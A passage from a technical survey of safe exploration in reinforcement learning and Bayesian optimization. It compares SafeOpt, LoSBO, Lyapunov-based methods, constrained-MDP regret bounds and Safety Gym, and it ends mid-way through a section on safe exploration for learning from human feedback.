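To test how much this matters, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with a norm of exactly 10. With a multiplier of 2, the intervals failed to contain the whole function in 27 per cent of data sets on average. An interval that is wrong only where the agent never goes may not cause an accident, so they also ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each function, with 20 measurements per run. The table compares SafeOpt under several settings with LoSBO, their own alternative that needs no norm limit. The last column shows how far the function's value at the best setting found had risen from the safety threshold towards the function's maximum.

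| Algorithm and setting | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that did not start | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, multiplier 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, norm limit 2.5 (too low) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, norm limit 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, norm limit 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
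| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

Fiedler and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.01, and the average failure rate in the second row is below 1 per cent even though the norm limit is wrong. That average is easy to misread, because the theorem's 1 per cent limit applies to each function separately and an engineer has only one system. If that system resembles the worst function, more than one run in eight is unsafe.

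Setting the norm limit too cautiously also causes problems. With twice the correct limit, two-thirds of the runs never began exploring. Users can't simply pick a very conservative limit because, as Fiedler and colleagues observe, nobody knows what value would count as very conservative.

Fiedler and colleagues generated these artificial, single-input functions to fit the model's kernel. A real system may not fit the kernel at all. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (2024) states that the safety claim depends in practice on the choice of kernel, the calibration of its parameters, and the norm and noise assumptions, among other things.

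### Remedies and their assumptions

The SafeOpt runs with a norm limit in the table already include one remedy, a smaller multiplier that still has a proof. Fiedler and colleagues use

$$b_t = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{2 \ln\left(\tfrac{1}{\delta}\det\left(I + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}K\right)\right)},$$

where $R$ limits the size of the noise, in the sense that large errors are about as rare as under a bell curve with standard deviation $R$. In the running example, with $R = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this comes to $B + 3.9$. If $B$ is 1, the lower end of the interval at the starting point is 0.30, and the agent can certify states up to 0.3 away. If $B$ is 10, the lower end is −0.59 and it can certify none. The formula makes the theorem usable, but only for someone who knows $B$. *Towards safe Bayesian optimization with Wiener kernel regression* (2025) offers another error bound, for noise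 that follows a bell curve.

LoSBO removes $B$ from the safety argument. It ignores the Gaussian process when it certifies states and uses only the raw measurement $y$ at $s'$, a maximum noise level $E$ and the Lipschitz constant. It admits a state $s$ if

$$y - E - L\,d(s,s') \geq h.$$

If a measurement is 0.8 and the noise is at most 0.2, the true value is at least 0.6, and the agent uses this lower bound to certify neighbours as before. The guarantee holds with certainty if $L$ and $E$ are correct. The Gaussian process still chooses where to measure, but a bad model can now only slow the search. However, LoSBO has no completeness theorem, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it fails to explore properly in some unusual cases, though they did not observe any.

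The noise assumption is also stricter than before. Bell-curve noise has no maximum, so no value of $E$ is certain to cover it. The agent in the earlier example would also make the same mistake under LoSBO if it assumed $L = 1$ when the truth was 2. The table's results do not cover this case, because Fiedler and colleagues calculated $L$ from the true function and added 10 per cent, which is impossible when the function is unknown. In the journal version of *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, they accept that users rarely know the exact constant and must use an upper limit. They argue that engineers can interpret $L$ because it is a maximum slope, and people who work with a machine often know roughly how sensitive it is.

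*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) disputes this advantage, arguing that estimating a Lipschitz constant is about as hard as estimating a norm. Its algorithm estimates the norm from data, deliberately on the high side, and has a safety theorem. But any finite set of measurements is compatible with functions of arbitrarily large norm, so a method of this kind must also assume something about which functions are likely. Fiedler and colleagues point out that an agent needs data to estimate $L$ but needs $L$ to collect data safely. The same problem applies to estimating the norm. Measurements within the seed can help if the seed is large and typical of the rest of the domain. For the Martian tests of GoOSE, Turchetta and colleagues fitted the model to 1,000 noisy height measurements from random locations on each map, the kind of data a satellite could supply before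 the rover moves.

A different response is to drop the smoothness assumptions and accept some failures. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) presents a method that keeps the rate of unsafe trials at a level the user chooses, whatever the safety function looks like. The level must be above zero, so the method suits a recommender system that occasionally suggests a film the user dislikes but is poorly suited to a rover that cannot survive a single fall.

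### A cheaper estimator

Gaussian processes are also slow, because each update uses all the measurements so far and the computation time grows with the cube of their number. In September 2026, Murali and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with a weighted average of the measurements taken within a fixed distance $w$ of each state. On a finite map, a new measurement changes only a few running totals for the states around it, so update time doesn't grow with the number of measurements.

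The CoLSafe-MDP algorithm completed its exploration phase on a 40-by-40 grid of Martian terrain in 0.79 seconds, compared with 10.73 seconds for an earlier method based on Gaussian processes. CoLSafe-MDP entered no unsafe states while exploring, and the earlier method entered one.

This faster method needs more measurements. Its average includes states up to $w$ away, so it can differ from the true value by as much as $Lw$, and more data does not remove this error. Murali and colleagues used $L = 0.08$ and $w = 1$, so each confidence interval always extends at least 0.08 either side of the estimate. The agent can certify a neighbouring square from a new estimate only if that estimate exceeds the threshold by more than 0.16, however many measurements it has taken.

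The safety theorem improves on SafeMDP's by not requiring a norm bound, but it still requires a known $L$. Murali and colleagues argue that $L$ is more intuitive to estimate from data than a norm. In their tests, they took the value 0.08 from a randomly generated grid and used it on the Martian terrain. No violations occurred there, which suggests that the algorithm can stay safe with a constant that wasn't derived from the terrain, at least on that map.

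## What can be guaranteed when the agent must also learn how its actions work?

SafeMDP and its successors assume that the rover always arrives at the square it chose. On loose sand it may slide into the next one, so knowing which squares are safe is no longer enough. Suppose the state changes according to

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t) + w_t,$$

where $w_t$ is random noise and the agent does not know the function $f$, called the dynamics. The agent now has to predict where each action leads, and it can improve its predictions only by acting.

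Prediction errors also build up. Suppose each prediction may be wrong by 1 centimetre and the system can magnify an existing error by 20 per cent at every step. After 20 steps, the predicted position may be wrong by almost 1.9 metres. An agent with momentum has to plan that far ahead, because a fast car on a clear stretch of road can already be unable to stop in time.

### Calibrated models

Most safety theorems for unknown dynamics start from a model that comes with error bounds. After $n$ rounds of data, the model gives a prediction $\mu_n(s,a)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma_n(s,a)$ for each state and action. It is *calibrated* if, for suitable multipliers $\beta_n$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

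$$|f_j(s,a) - \mu_{n,j}(s,a)| \leq \beta_n\,\sigma_{n,j}(s,a) \ \text{ for all } s, a, j \text{ and } n,$$

where $j$ numbers the components of the state, such as position and speed. This is much stricter than the usual meaning of the word. A weather forecaster whose 95 per cent intervals contain the truth 95 per cent of the time is well calibrated in the ordinary sense, but here a single miss at any state, action or time breaks the condition. If the condition holds, the true dynamics are always among the models that fit within the bounds, so a policy that is safe in all those models is safe in reality.

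A Gaussian process is calibrated if the noise follows a bell curve and each component of $f$ has a norm of at most a known $B$. Vignola and colleagues use the multiplier

$$\beta_n = B + \sqrt{2\left(\gamma_{nT} + 1 + \ln(d/\delta)\right)},$$

where $d$ is the number of state components, $T$ is the length of an episode and $\gamma_{nT}$ is the most information that $nT$ observations could give about $f$. Engineers therefore face the problem of choosing a norm limit again, this time for the dynamics.

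### Regions of attraction

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) presents an early method of this kind for tasks such as balancing a pendulum, where the agent has to bring a system to a target state and keep it there. The agent is safe as long as the system stays in the policy's *region of attraction*, a set of states that the system never leaves under that policy and from which it eventually reaches the target.

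Control engineers find such regions with a Lyapunov function $v$, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. For a mechanical system, its energy is often a good choice. Consider all states $x$ with $v(x) \leq c$. If the policy $\pi$ lowers $v$ at each of them except the target, so that

$$v(f(x, \pi(x))) < v(x),$$

the system can only go "downhill" and the set is a region of attraction. A claim about the whole future thus reduces to a check of one step from each state.

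Since the agent does not know $f$, it uses the highest value that $v$ could take after the step. It also cannot check infinitely many states, so it checks a grid in which no state is more than $\tau$ from a grid point. The condition becomes

$$v(\mu_n(x,\pi(x))) + L_v\,\beta_n\,\sigma_n(x,\pi(x)) < v(x) - L_{\Delta v}\,\tau,$$

where $L_v$ limits how steeply $v$ changes and $L_{\Delta v}$ limits how steeply the one-step change in $v$ varies between grid points.

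For example, let $v(x) = x^2$ for $x$ between −1 and 1, which gives $L_v = 2$. At $x = 0.5$, $v$ is 0.25. If the model predicts a next state of 0.3 with an error of at most 0.05, $v$ at the next state is at most $0.09 + 2 \times 0.05 = 0.19$. The state passes if the grid is fine enough for the last term to be below 0.06. If the error could be as large as 0.1, the upper limit is 0.29, which is above 0.25, so the state fails even if the prediction is exactly right.

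The agent starts with a policy that works in some small region around the target. It then repeats three steps.

1. It looks for the policy and the largest $c$ for which every grid point in the region passes.
2. It collects data at an informative state and action from which it will not leave the region.
3. It updates the model, which narrows the error bounds and lets more states pass.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every region certified in this way lies inside the true region of attraction. Berkenkamp and colleagues trained a neural network to balance a simulated pendulum, which never fell during learning.

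The theorem requires dynamics without random noise. Wendl and colleagues criticise the method for its manual resets and its grid. With 100 points per dimension, the grid has 10,000 points for a pendulum, whose state is an angle and a speed, but $10^{14}$ for a car with seven state variables.

Planning a few steps ahead at a time avoids the grid. In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019) compute error bounds for each planned trajectory and require it to end in a set already known to be safe. This ensures that the agent will still have a safe action at the next step, so a plan cannot end with the helicopter just above the ground and falling. They tested the method on a simulated pendulum and on a pole balanced on a cart. But the agent has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, and Wendl and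 colleagues point out that such methods do not guarantee that it will ever find a good policy.

### How far a safe region can grow

Yang and colleagues ask how large a region an agent can ever explore safely. Their model lists the possible next states for each state and action. A *feasible zone* is a set of state-action pairs in which every state is allowed and every possible next state has at least one action in the zone. An agent that starts in the zone can therefore stay there forever.

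The agent first computes the largest feasible zone under its current model. It tries every action in the zone and replaces each action's list of possible next states with the one it observed. For actions outside the zone, it uses a Lipschitz constant $L$ for the dynamics to delete any next state that would contradict the data. With shorter lists, it can compute a larger zone and repeat the process. Yang and colleagues prove that the lists never grow and the zone never shrinks. With finitely many states and actions, the process ends in what they call an equilibrium, where neither can change any more. They also prove that the largest zone under the current model can grow only if the agent learns about actions outside it. Some continuity assumption is therefore unavoidable, since all the data come from inside the zone.

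This is a hard guarantee if the first lists contain the true next states and $L$ is not too small. Yang and colleagues simplified one step because finding every next state that contradicts the data is NP-hard. Their program compares possible next states with one list at a time and misses some contradictions. The extra entries this leaves in the lists can only make the agent more cautious, so the shortcut may reduce exploration but does not weaken the guarantee.

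The program had no recorded violations in three small simulations. With the default settings, the agent explored all of the zone that would be feasible under the true dynamics in the first task, which had a position, a speed and five possible forces. It explored 96 per cent of the zone for a unicycle avoiding an obstacle, but only 52 per cent for a pendulum. In the first task, the initial lists were centred on the true next states and were exact near the resting point, so the test could not show what happens when the initial model is wrong.

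In that task the true Lipschitz constant was 1.73. The agent explored the whole zone with $L = 1.90$, but only 1.08 per cent of it with $L = 2.00$. Yang and colleagues recommend starting with a high estimate and lowering it until the agent explores enough, without going below the true value. Someone who does not know the true value cannot be sure when to stop lowering the estimate, though Yang and colleagues suggest estimating the constant from earlier data.

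The computation is also heavy. The first task has just 6,355 state-action pairs, but the worst-case running time grows with the cube of that number, and 6,355 cubed is more than 250 billion.

### Limits on expected cost

Three newer methods, all from groups at ETH Zurich, allow for Gaussian noise but guarantee only that the expected total cost of an episode stays within a limit $d$. Let $J_c(\pi, f)$ be this expected cost when the agent follows policy $\pi$ and the dynamics are $f$.

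The noise makes one part of the mathematics easier. If two models' predictions differ by much less than the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the noise, the next states they predict have almost the same probabilities. If the predictions never differ by more than $\varepsilon$, the expected costs over $T$ steps differ by at most

$$T^2\, C_{\max}\, \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma},$$

where $C_{\max}$ is the highest cost of a single step. This grows with the square of the episode's length, whereas the position error in the earlier example grew exponentially. It is still a demanding bound. With 100 steps, $C_{\max} = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the predictions must agree to within 0.00001 to ensure that the expected costs differ by no more than 1.

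The algorithm of As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, keeps a set of safe policies instead of safe states. People must supply the first members. For each policy in the set, the agent calculates the highest expected cost under any model that fits the data so far. It may add a new policy $\pi$ if the set contains a policy $\pi'$ with

$$\max_{\tilde f}\, J_c(\pi', \tilde f) + D(\pi, \pi') \leq d,$$

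where $D$ limits how much the change from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ can raise the cost. The agent then runs whichever safe policy it expects to pass through the most uncertain states. After a fixed number of such episodes, it switches to maximising reward.

As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy the agent runs respects the cost limit. They also prove that the agent ends with a nearly optimal policy among those it can reach from the initial set in a given number of safe expansions. However, their bound on the number of exploratory episodes grows with at least the sixth power of the episode's length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by 64 or more. $D$ is also very strict. With the numbers above, and dynamics that shift the next state by up to one unit per unit of action, the agent can use a policy with a spare budget of 1 to certify only policies whose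 actions differ from that policy's by at most about 0.00001.

ActSafe ignores reward while it explores, so the agent may perform very badly in that phase. Wendl and colleagues avoid a separate exploration phase by letting the agent pursue reward from the start and hand control to a cautious "prior" policy when necessary. At each step $t$, the agent takes its preferred action $a_t$ only if

$$\sum_{k<t} \gamma^k c(s_k, a_k) + \gamma^t\, Q_n(s_t, a_t) < d.$$

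The sum is the cost so far, and $Q_n$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking $a_t$ and then following the prior policy. If the limit is 10 and the cost so far is 4, the agent may take an action with an estimate of 5 but not one with an estimate of 7 (ignoring discounting). Wendl and colleagues calculate $Q_n$ with the average model and add an extra cost wherever that model is uncertain, to avoid searching for the worst possible model.

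The agent practises in a simulation built from its own model. A simulated episode ends when the prior policy would take over, and the agent then receives the prior policy's worst-case expected reward. It therefore learns to avoid a takeover when it can do better itself. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages it to gather data. Wendl and colleagues prove that cumulative regret over $N$ episodes is at most a constant times $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}$, where $\Gamma$ measures how much there is to learn about the dynamics. If $\Gamma$ grows slowly enough with $N$, the average regret per episode tends to zero.

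The proof requires that from every state, not just the usual starting point, the prior policy's expected future cost is no higher than that of the best policy allowed by the limit. A policy that drives a car carefully but has never learned to recover from a skid might not qualify.

Vignola and colleagues handle the search for the worst model differently. Before learning starts, their agent draws $M$ random functions from the Gaussian process, each a possible version of the dynamics. When new data arrive, it adjusts any that fall outside the error bounds. It may use a policy only if the expected cost is at most $d - \Delta$ in all $M$ versions. If one version is within $\zeta$ of the true dynamics everywhere, a suitable margin $\Delta$ makes the policy safe under the true dynamics too. The agent must also choose policies that visit sufficiently uncertain states, and it stops exploring when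 no safe policy does.

The chance that one of the random functions is close enough to the truth depends on their number. To make it at least $1-\delta$, the theorem requires

$$M \geq \frac{\log \delta}{\log\left(1 - e^{-d_x\left(B^2/2 + \phi(\zeta)\right)}\right)},$$

where $d_x$ is the number of state components and $\phi(\zeta)$ is a positive number that increases as $\zeta$ gets smaller. For two components and $\delta = 0.05$, this is more than 160 functions if $B = 2$ and more than 200 billion if $B = 5$, even with $\phi(\zeta)$ left out. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the number can be large and report that far fewer are enough in practice.

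### What ran in the experiments

The programs researchers tested differ from the algorithms in these three theorems. The table lists the dynamics model and safety result for each test. An *ensemble* is a group of neural networks trained to make the same prediction, and their disagreement serves as the measure of uncertainty.

| Test | Dynamics model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| As and colleagues, simulated pendulum and cart-pole | Gaussian process | No cost during exploration |
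| As and colleagues, simulated robot with camera | Ensemble | Far fewer violations than rival methods, but not zero |
| Wendl and colleagues, five simulated tasks | Ensemble | Estimated expected cost within the limit throughout |
| Wendl and colleagues, real race car | Ensemble | Average cost within the limit throughout |
| Vignola and colleagues, simulated pendulum and cart-pole | Gaussian process, 30 samples | No violations in the main tests |
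| Vignola and colleagues, real race car | Ensemble of five | Average cost within the limit throughout |

The Gaussian process tests follow the theorems most closely, but they still differ from them. As and colleagues replaced the rule for adding policies with a simpler, more cautious one and approximated its search for the worst model. Vignola and colleagues used 30 samples and discouraged violations with a penalty, although the theorem assumes that the agent meets the constraints exactly. Their theory also does not cover their main tests, in which they drew new randomness at every time step instead of keeping each sampled function fixed.

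In a separate comparison, they tried the sampling method that the theory does cover, still with 30 samples, and found no violations. A variant that drew new functions after each update slightly exceeded the limit in the cart-pole task. Both groups also tested agents that relied on the average prediction and ignored its uncertainty, and these agents violated the constraints. This is good evidence that accounting for the model's uncertainty matters, although the tests do not confirm the exact bounds.

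Using an ensemble departs further from the theory. Gaussian processes work poorly for tasks like the race car's, whose model had 45 inputs, including past measurements to compensate for delays. But nothing ensures that an ensemble is calibrated, because all its networks may make the same wrong prediction. As and colleagues mention methods for recalibrating neural networks, but the error bounds can be checked only where there is data. Vignola and colleagues state that their ensemble version is a heuristic that "does not inherit the GP theorems".

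The agents with ensembles also needed experience before the safety tests began. As and colleagues let their agent collect data for 200,000 steps without penalising unsafe behaviour. This was less than 5 per cent of all the data, but a real robot could do serious damage in that time. For the race car, Vignola and colleagues first collected 25,000 real transitions with a safe but mediocre policy. Wendl and colleagues obtained their prior policy from a simulator based on the car's physics, and learning on the real car then roughly doubled its reward.

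The car had to reach a goal behind obstacles made of tyres while a computer updated its controls 60 times a second. Vignola and colleagues defined the cost as the kinetic energy lost in collisions and set the limit at 15 to allow light contact with the tyres. They ran 75 episodes with each of three random seeds, while Wendl and colleagues used five seeds. Both groups reported costs averaged over the seeds, so their results support a claim about average cost but do not show that every run stayed within the limit.

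Someone also has to put the car back at the start after each episode. Both groups name learning without resets and high-probability guarantees about individual states as open problems.

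## What does a limit on average cost promise?

The race cars' average cost stayed within the limit, but no theorem covers the neural networks that drove them. Researchers can prove more about constrained MDPs with few enough states and actions to list in a table, where an agent can learn the transition probabilities by counting. The agent usually runs for $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, with a reset after each episode and a cost between 0 and 1 at every step. It starts without knowing the transitions, rewards or costs. It should keep $J_c(\pi_k)$, the expected total cost of its policy in episode $k$, at or below the limit $d$. Many of the best-known algorithms exceed the limit while they learn, and their theorems bound only the total excess.

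### A price on cost

The primal-dual method puts a price on cost, called the multiplier $\lambda$, and looks for a solution to

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \geq 0}\ \left[J(\pi) - \lambda\left(J_c(\pi) - d\right)\right].$$

The agent improves its policy as if its reward were $r - \lambda c$, which any ordinary learning algorithm can do. It then adjusts the price:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\left(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\left(J_c(\pi_k) - d\right)\right),$$

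where $\eta$ is a step size. The price rises after an episode over the limit and falls after one below it.

Suppose a delivery robot has a cost limit of 10 and two routes. The fast route has an expected return of 100 and an expected cost of 14. The slow route has an expected return of 80 and an expected cost of 6. The routes are equally good at a price of 2.5. The robot starts with a price of 0 and a step size of 0.1, knows the expected return and cost of each route, and always takes the better route at the current price.

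| Episode | Price | Route | Cost minus limit | Running total | Running total, excesses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Fast | +4 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 2.4 | Fast | +4 | 28 | 28 |
| 8 | 2.8 | Slow | −4 | 24 | 28 |
| 9 | 2.4 | Fast | +4 | 28 | 32 |
| 10 | 2.8 | Slow | −4 | 24 | 32 |
| 1,007 | 2.4 | Fast | +4 | 28 | 2,028 |

From the seventh episode on, the robot alternates between the routes. The running total never exceeds 28, although the robot breaks the limit every second episode. Its regret looks equally good. The best policy within the limit chooses the route for each trip by tossing a fair coin, for an expected cost of 10 and an expected return of 90. The alternating robot also averages 90, and the fast trips at the start put its total return 70 ahead, so its regret after 1,007 episodes is −70.

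Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, call this effect cancellation of errors. They distinguish two ways to add up violations:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(J_c(\pi_k) - d\right) \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\left(0,\ J_c(\pi_k) - d\right).$$

In the first sum, an episode that stays below the limit can offset one that exceeds it. The second sum counts only the excesses, so bounding it gives a stronger guarantee. Efroni and colleagues could bound only the first sum for their primal-dual algorithm, and they believed this was a weakness of the algorithm rather than of their proof.

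### Optimistic planning

Efroni and colleagues also analysed an optimistic method that does not rely on cancellation. Before each episode, the agent considers every constrained MDP that fits its data and looks for the policy with the highest return in any of them, subject to the limit. It assigns each action the lowest plausible cost, so it learns that a policy is too costly by using it. If the agent estimates the fast route's cost at 12 with an error of up to 3, the true cost could be 9, which is within the limit, so the agent may take that route. Once more trips have reduced the error to 1, the lowest plausible cost is 11 and the agent stops taking it.

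If the error bounds hold, the true best policy passes this test, so the agent never rules it out. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the total lost reward and the total excess cost over $K$ episodes each grow roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{K}$, even when good episodes aren't allowed to offset bad ones. Running four times as many episodes therefore roughly doubles each total and halves the average per episode.

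*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives a bound on violations of about $H^2\sqrt{S^3AK}$ for $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, with $S$ states and $A$ actions. No agent can incur a total cost above $HK$, so the bound is informative only if $K$ is greater than $H^2S^3A$. With 20 states, 5 actions and 10 steps per episode, that takes more than 4 million episodes, even without the constants and logarithms that the formula leaves out.

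The optimistic method also must solve a linear program in every episode, with a number of variables proportional to $S^2AH$. Primal-dual methods need much less computation, so researchers wanted one without cancellation.

*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) presents the first efficient algorithm of this kind with a proof. It adds a bonus for randomness in the policy and a term that pulls the penalty weight slightly towards zero at each update. The delivery robot would then shift gradually from one route to the other as the penalty weight changed, and its oscillations would die down. In tests on small, randomly generated environments where reward and safety conflicted, the standard primal-dual algorithm kept breaking the limit throughout. Changing its learning rate affected how fast it oscillated but not how far. The new algorithm settled down,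 but Müller and colleagues chose its settings by experiment because the theorem's settings would have needed many more episodes to show a benefit.

The total excess over $K$ episodes provably grows no faster than $K^{0.93}$, even when episodes below the limit don't offset those above it. The average excess per episode therefore tends to zero, but the bound on it shrinks very slowly. Halving that bound takes about 20,000 times as many episodes.

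Later that year, *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) reduced the growth to $\sqrt{K}$. Its penalty on cost is zero if the policy meets the limit under optimistic estimates, and otherwise a fixed value high enough to outweigh any reward gained by breaking the limit. To set that value, users must know the largest safety margin (the amount by which expected cost falls below the limit) that any policy can achieve.

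### Staying within the limit in every episode

A total violation that grows with $\sqrt{K}$ has no upper limit, and most of the violations may come early, when the agent knows least. To rule out violations, the agent needs a policy that it knows to be strictly safe, with an expected cost $c_0$ below $d$. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can combine safety in every episode with sublinear regret, even in simple bandit problems.

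The algorithm of Liu and colleagues uses optimistic estimates of reward and pessimistic estimates of cost. It follows the known policy until that policy's pessimistic cost estimate, computed from the data alone, falls below $(d + c_0)/2$, where $d$ is the limit and $c_0$ is the policy's known cost. With a limit of 10 and a known cost of 6, the estimate has to fall below 8. The estimates are then good enough to certify other policies close to the known one, and the agent starts choosing the policy with the highest optimistic reward estimate among those whose pessimistic cost is at most $d$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy it uses has an expected cost of at most $d$.

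Stradi and colleagues let the agent try other policies from the first episode. At the start of each episode, the agent randomly chooses between the known policy and an untested one. In the first episode of $H$ steps, it chooses the known policy with probability

$$\frac{H - d}{H - c_0}.$$

With 100 steps, a limit of 10 and a known policy whose expected cost is 6, the agent uses the known policy with probability 90/94, or about 96 per cent, and an untested policy otherwise. Even if the untested policy has the maximum cost of 100, the expected cost is $\frac{90}{94} \times 6 + \frac{4}{94} \times 100 = 10$. As the agent learns, it can use new policies more often.

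This counts as zero violation, and the literature calls the requirement a "hard constraint". But the guarantee averages over the agent's random choice of policy. In about 4 per cent of first episodes, the agent uses a policy it knows nothing about, and the episode may go as badly as possible. "Hard" is therefore a much weaker term here than in the classification of Krasowski and colleagues, where a hard guarantee excludes every unsafe outcome in the model. Averaging also explains why the delivery robot counts as safe in every episode if it chooses its route by coin toss, but as unsafe in half of them if it alternates between the same two routes. In both cases, about half of the trips have an expected cost of 14.

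Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that the results of Liu et al. and Stradi et al. rest on three strong assumptions: the agent knows a strictly safe policy, someone resets it periodically, and it observes the costs. Because of these assumptions, the two-environment argument doesn't apply to the results. The safe policy supplies prior knowledge, and resets make mistakes recoverable. The agent needs to observe the costs because it can estimate a policy's expected cost only from the costs it sees. A robot that damages something outside its sensors' range would count the episode as safe.

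Stradi and colleagues consider a known safe policy realistic because many applications have a "do-nothing" option. For a helicopter, doing nothing is safe only while it is parked. The agent must also know, or be able to establish, a reliable upper limit on the policy's expected cost. In the random choice above, if the known policy's expected cost is really 8 instead of 6, the expected cost of the first episode could be almost 12.

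If a strictly safe policy exists but the agent does not know one, some early violations are unavoidable. Stradi and colleagues keep total violations below a constant, however long the run, by first searching for a safe policy and then using it as before. Their bound on the search grows with the inverse fourth power of the largest achievable margin, so halving that margin multiplies the bound by 16. Liu and colleagues also prove a constant bound for this case, but their bound allows cancellation.

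### The value of a safety margin

The known policy's margin, $m = d - c_0$, determines how fast the agent can learn. If the known policy's cost were 9 instead of 6, the agent could try the untested policy in only about 1 per cent of first episodes. In Liu and colleagues' theorem, the main term of the regret bound is proportional to $\sqrt{K}/m$.

Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, showed that a small initial margin need not slow the agent down for the whole run. Let $\rho$ be the largest margin that any policy can achieve, which the agent does not know. Their algorithm first looks for a policy with a margin of at least $\rho/2$, keeping every episode within the limit as it does so. It then uses that policy as its new fallback. Its regret is at most of order

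$$\frac{\sqrt{K}}{\rho} + \frac{1}{m\rho},$$

ignoring logarithms and the size of the environment. If $m = 0.1$, $\rho = 2$ and $K = 10{,}000$, this expression is 55, compared with 1,000 for $\sqrt{K}/m$. Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm that respects the limit in every episode can improve on this dependence on $K$, $m$ and $\rho$, apart from logarithms.

The margin matters even when exploration is harmless. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, gave the learner a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. They asked how many samples it needs to find a policy whose return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If the final policy may also break the constraint by up to $\varepsilon$, the number is about

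$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2},$$

the same as without any constraint. If the policy must meet the constraint exactly, the number is about

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\rho^2}.$$

Provably, no method can do substantially better in either case. Strict compliance takes $1/((1-\gamma)\rho)^2$ times as many samples, where $\rho$ is the largest margin. With $\gamma = 0.99$, discounted totals range from 0 to 100. Strict compliance then takes 100 times as many samples if $\rho = 10$ and 10,000 times as many if $\rho = 1$.

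The learner needs the extra samples because it has to aim for a slightly tighter limit than the real one, to allow for errors in its estimates. Tightening the limit by $\Delta$ can reduce the return by as much as $\Delta/((1-\gamma)\rho)$. To lose no more than $\varepsilon$, the learner must keep $\Delta$ below $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\rho$ and estimate costs at least that accurately. The number of samples grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, which gives the extra factor.

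*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) uses the same tightening for agents that maximise their long-run average reward. With several constraints, the known bounds are further apart. In *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025), the bound for approximate compliance is proportional to the number of constraints, while the bound for strict compliance grows with the cube of that number, though the cube may be an artefact of the proof.

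### Constrained Policy Optimization and Safety Gym

None of these bounds covers a robot controlled by a neural network. The best-known early attempt to bring similar theory to neural networks was Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam, Held and colleagues published in 2017. Efroni and colleagues describe it as a practical form of conservative exploration in which the baseline changes at every update. CPO looks for the best policy close to the current one that should respect the limit according to an approximation based on recent data. In theory, the new policy's expected cost is at most

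$$d + \frac{\sqrt{2D}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $D$ limits the average change in the policy and $\epsilon$ is the largest expected one-step change in cost, in any state, from switching to the new policy. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $D = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the second term is 140. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so at these settings the theorem guarantees nothing.

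In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei at OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots must reach goals or push objects while avoiding hazards. They found that CPO failed to meet the cost limit in most of the tasks, which they attributed to approximation errors. Simpler primal-dual methods came closer to meeting the limit, though the theory behind them is weaker. Such benchmarks show how methods behave on particular tasks, but they can't establish a bound for other environments.

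### Safe exploration with human feedback

In November 2026, *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* extended the requirement of safety in every episode to agents that learn from people's judgements, such as language models. People say which of two responses is more helpful and which is more harmless, and whether individual responses are harmless enough. The agent never sees a numerical reward or cost. It tries to become more helpful while keeping its expected score for each kind of harmlessness above a threshold.

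To find out how to improve, the agent makes small random changes to its policy's parameters and has people compare the results. The guarantee is that, with high probability, every policy the agent uses to collect data meets all the thresholds, including both the main policy and these experimental ones.

The algorithm, ZO-LBPG, maximises the expected helpfulness plus

$$\eta \sum_i \log(\text{margin}_i),$$

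where $\text{margin}_i$ is the amount by which the policy exceeds threshold $i$ and $\eta$ is a small weight. The logarithm falls without limit as a margin approaches zero, which pushes the agent back from the boundary. The agent estimates each margin from the judgements, subtracts an error allowance, and limits its step so that no update uses up more than half of any margin.

The starting policy must already exceed every threshold by a known amount. A language model that developers have fine-tuned on examples of good behaviour might qualify, but someone has to establish this first. The safety proof also assumes that:

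- a known formula relates the underlying scores to the probability of each human judgement;
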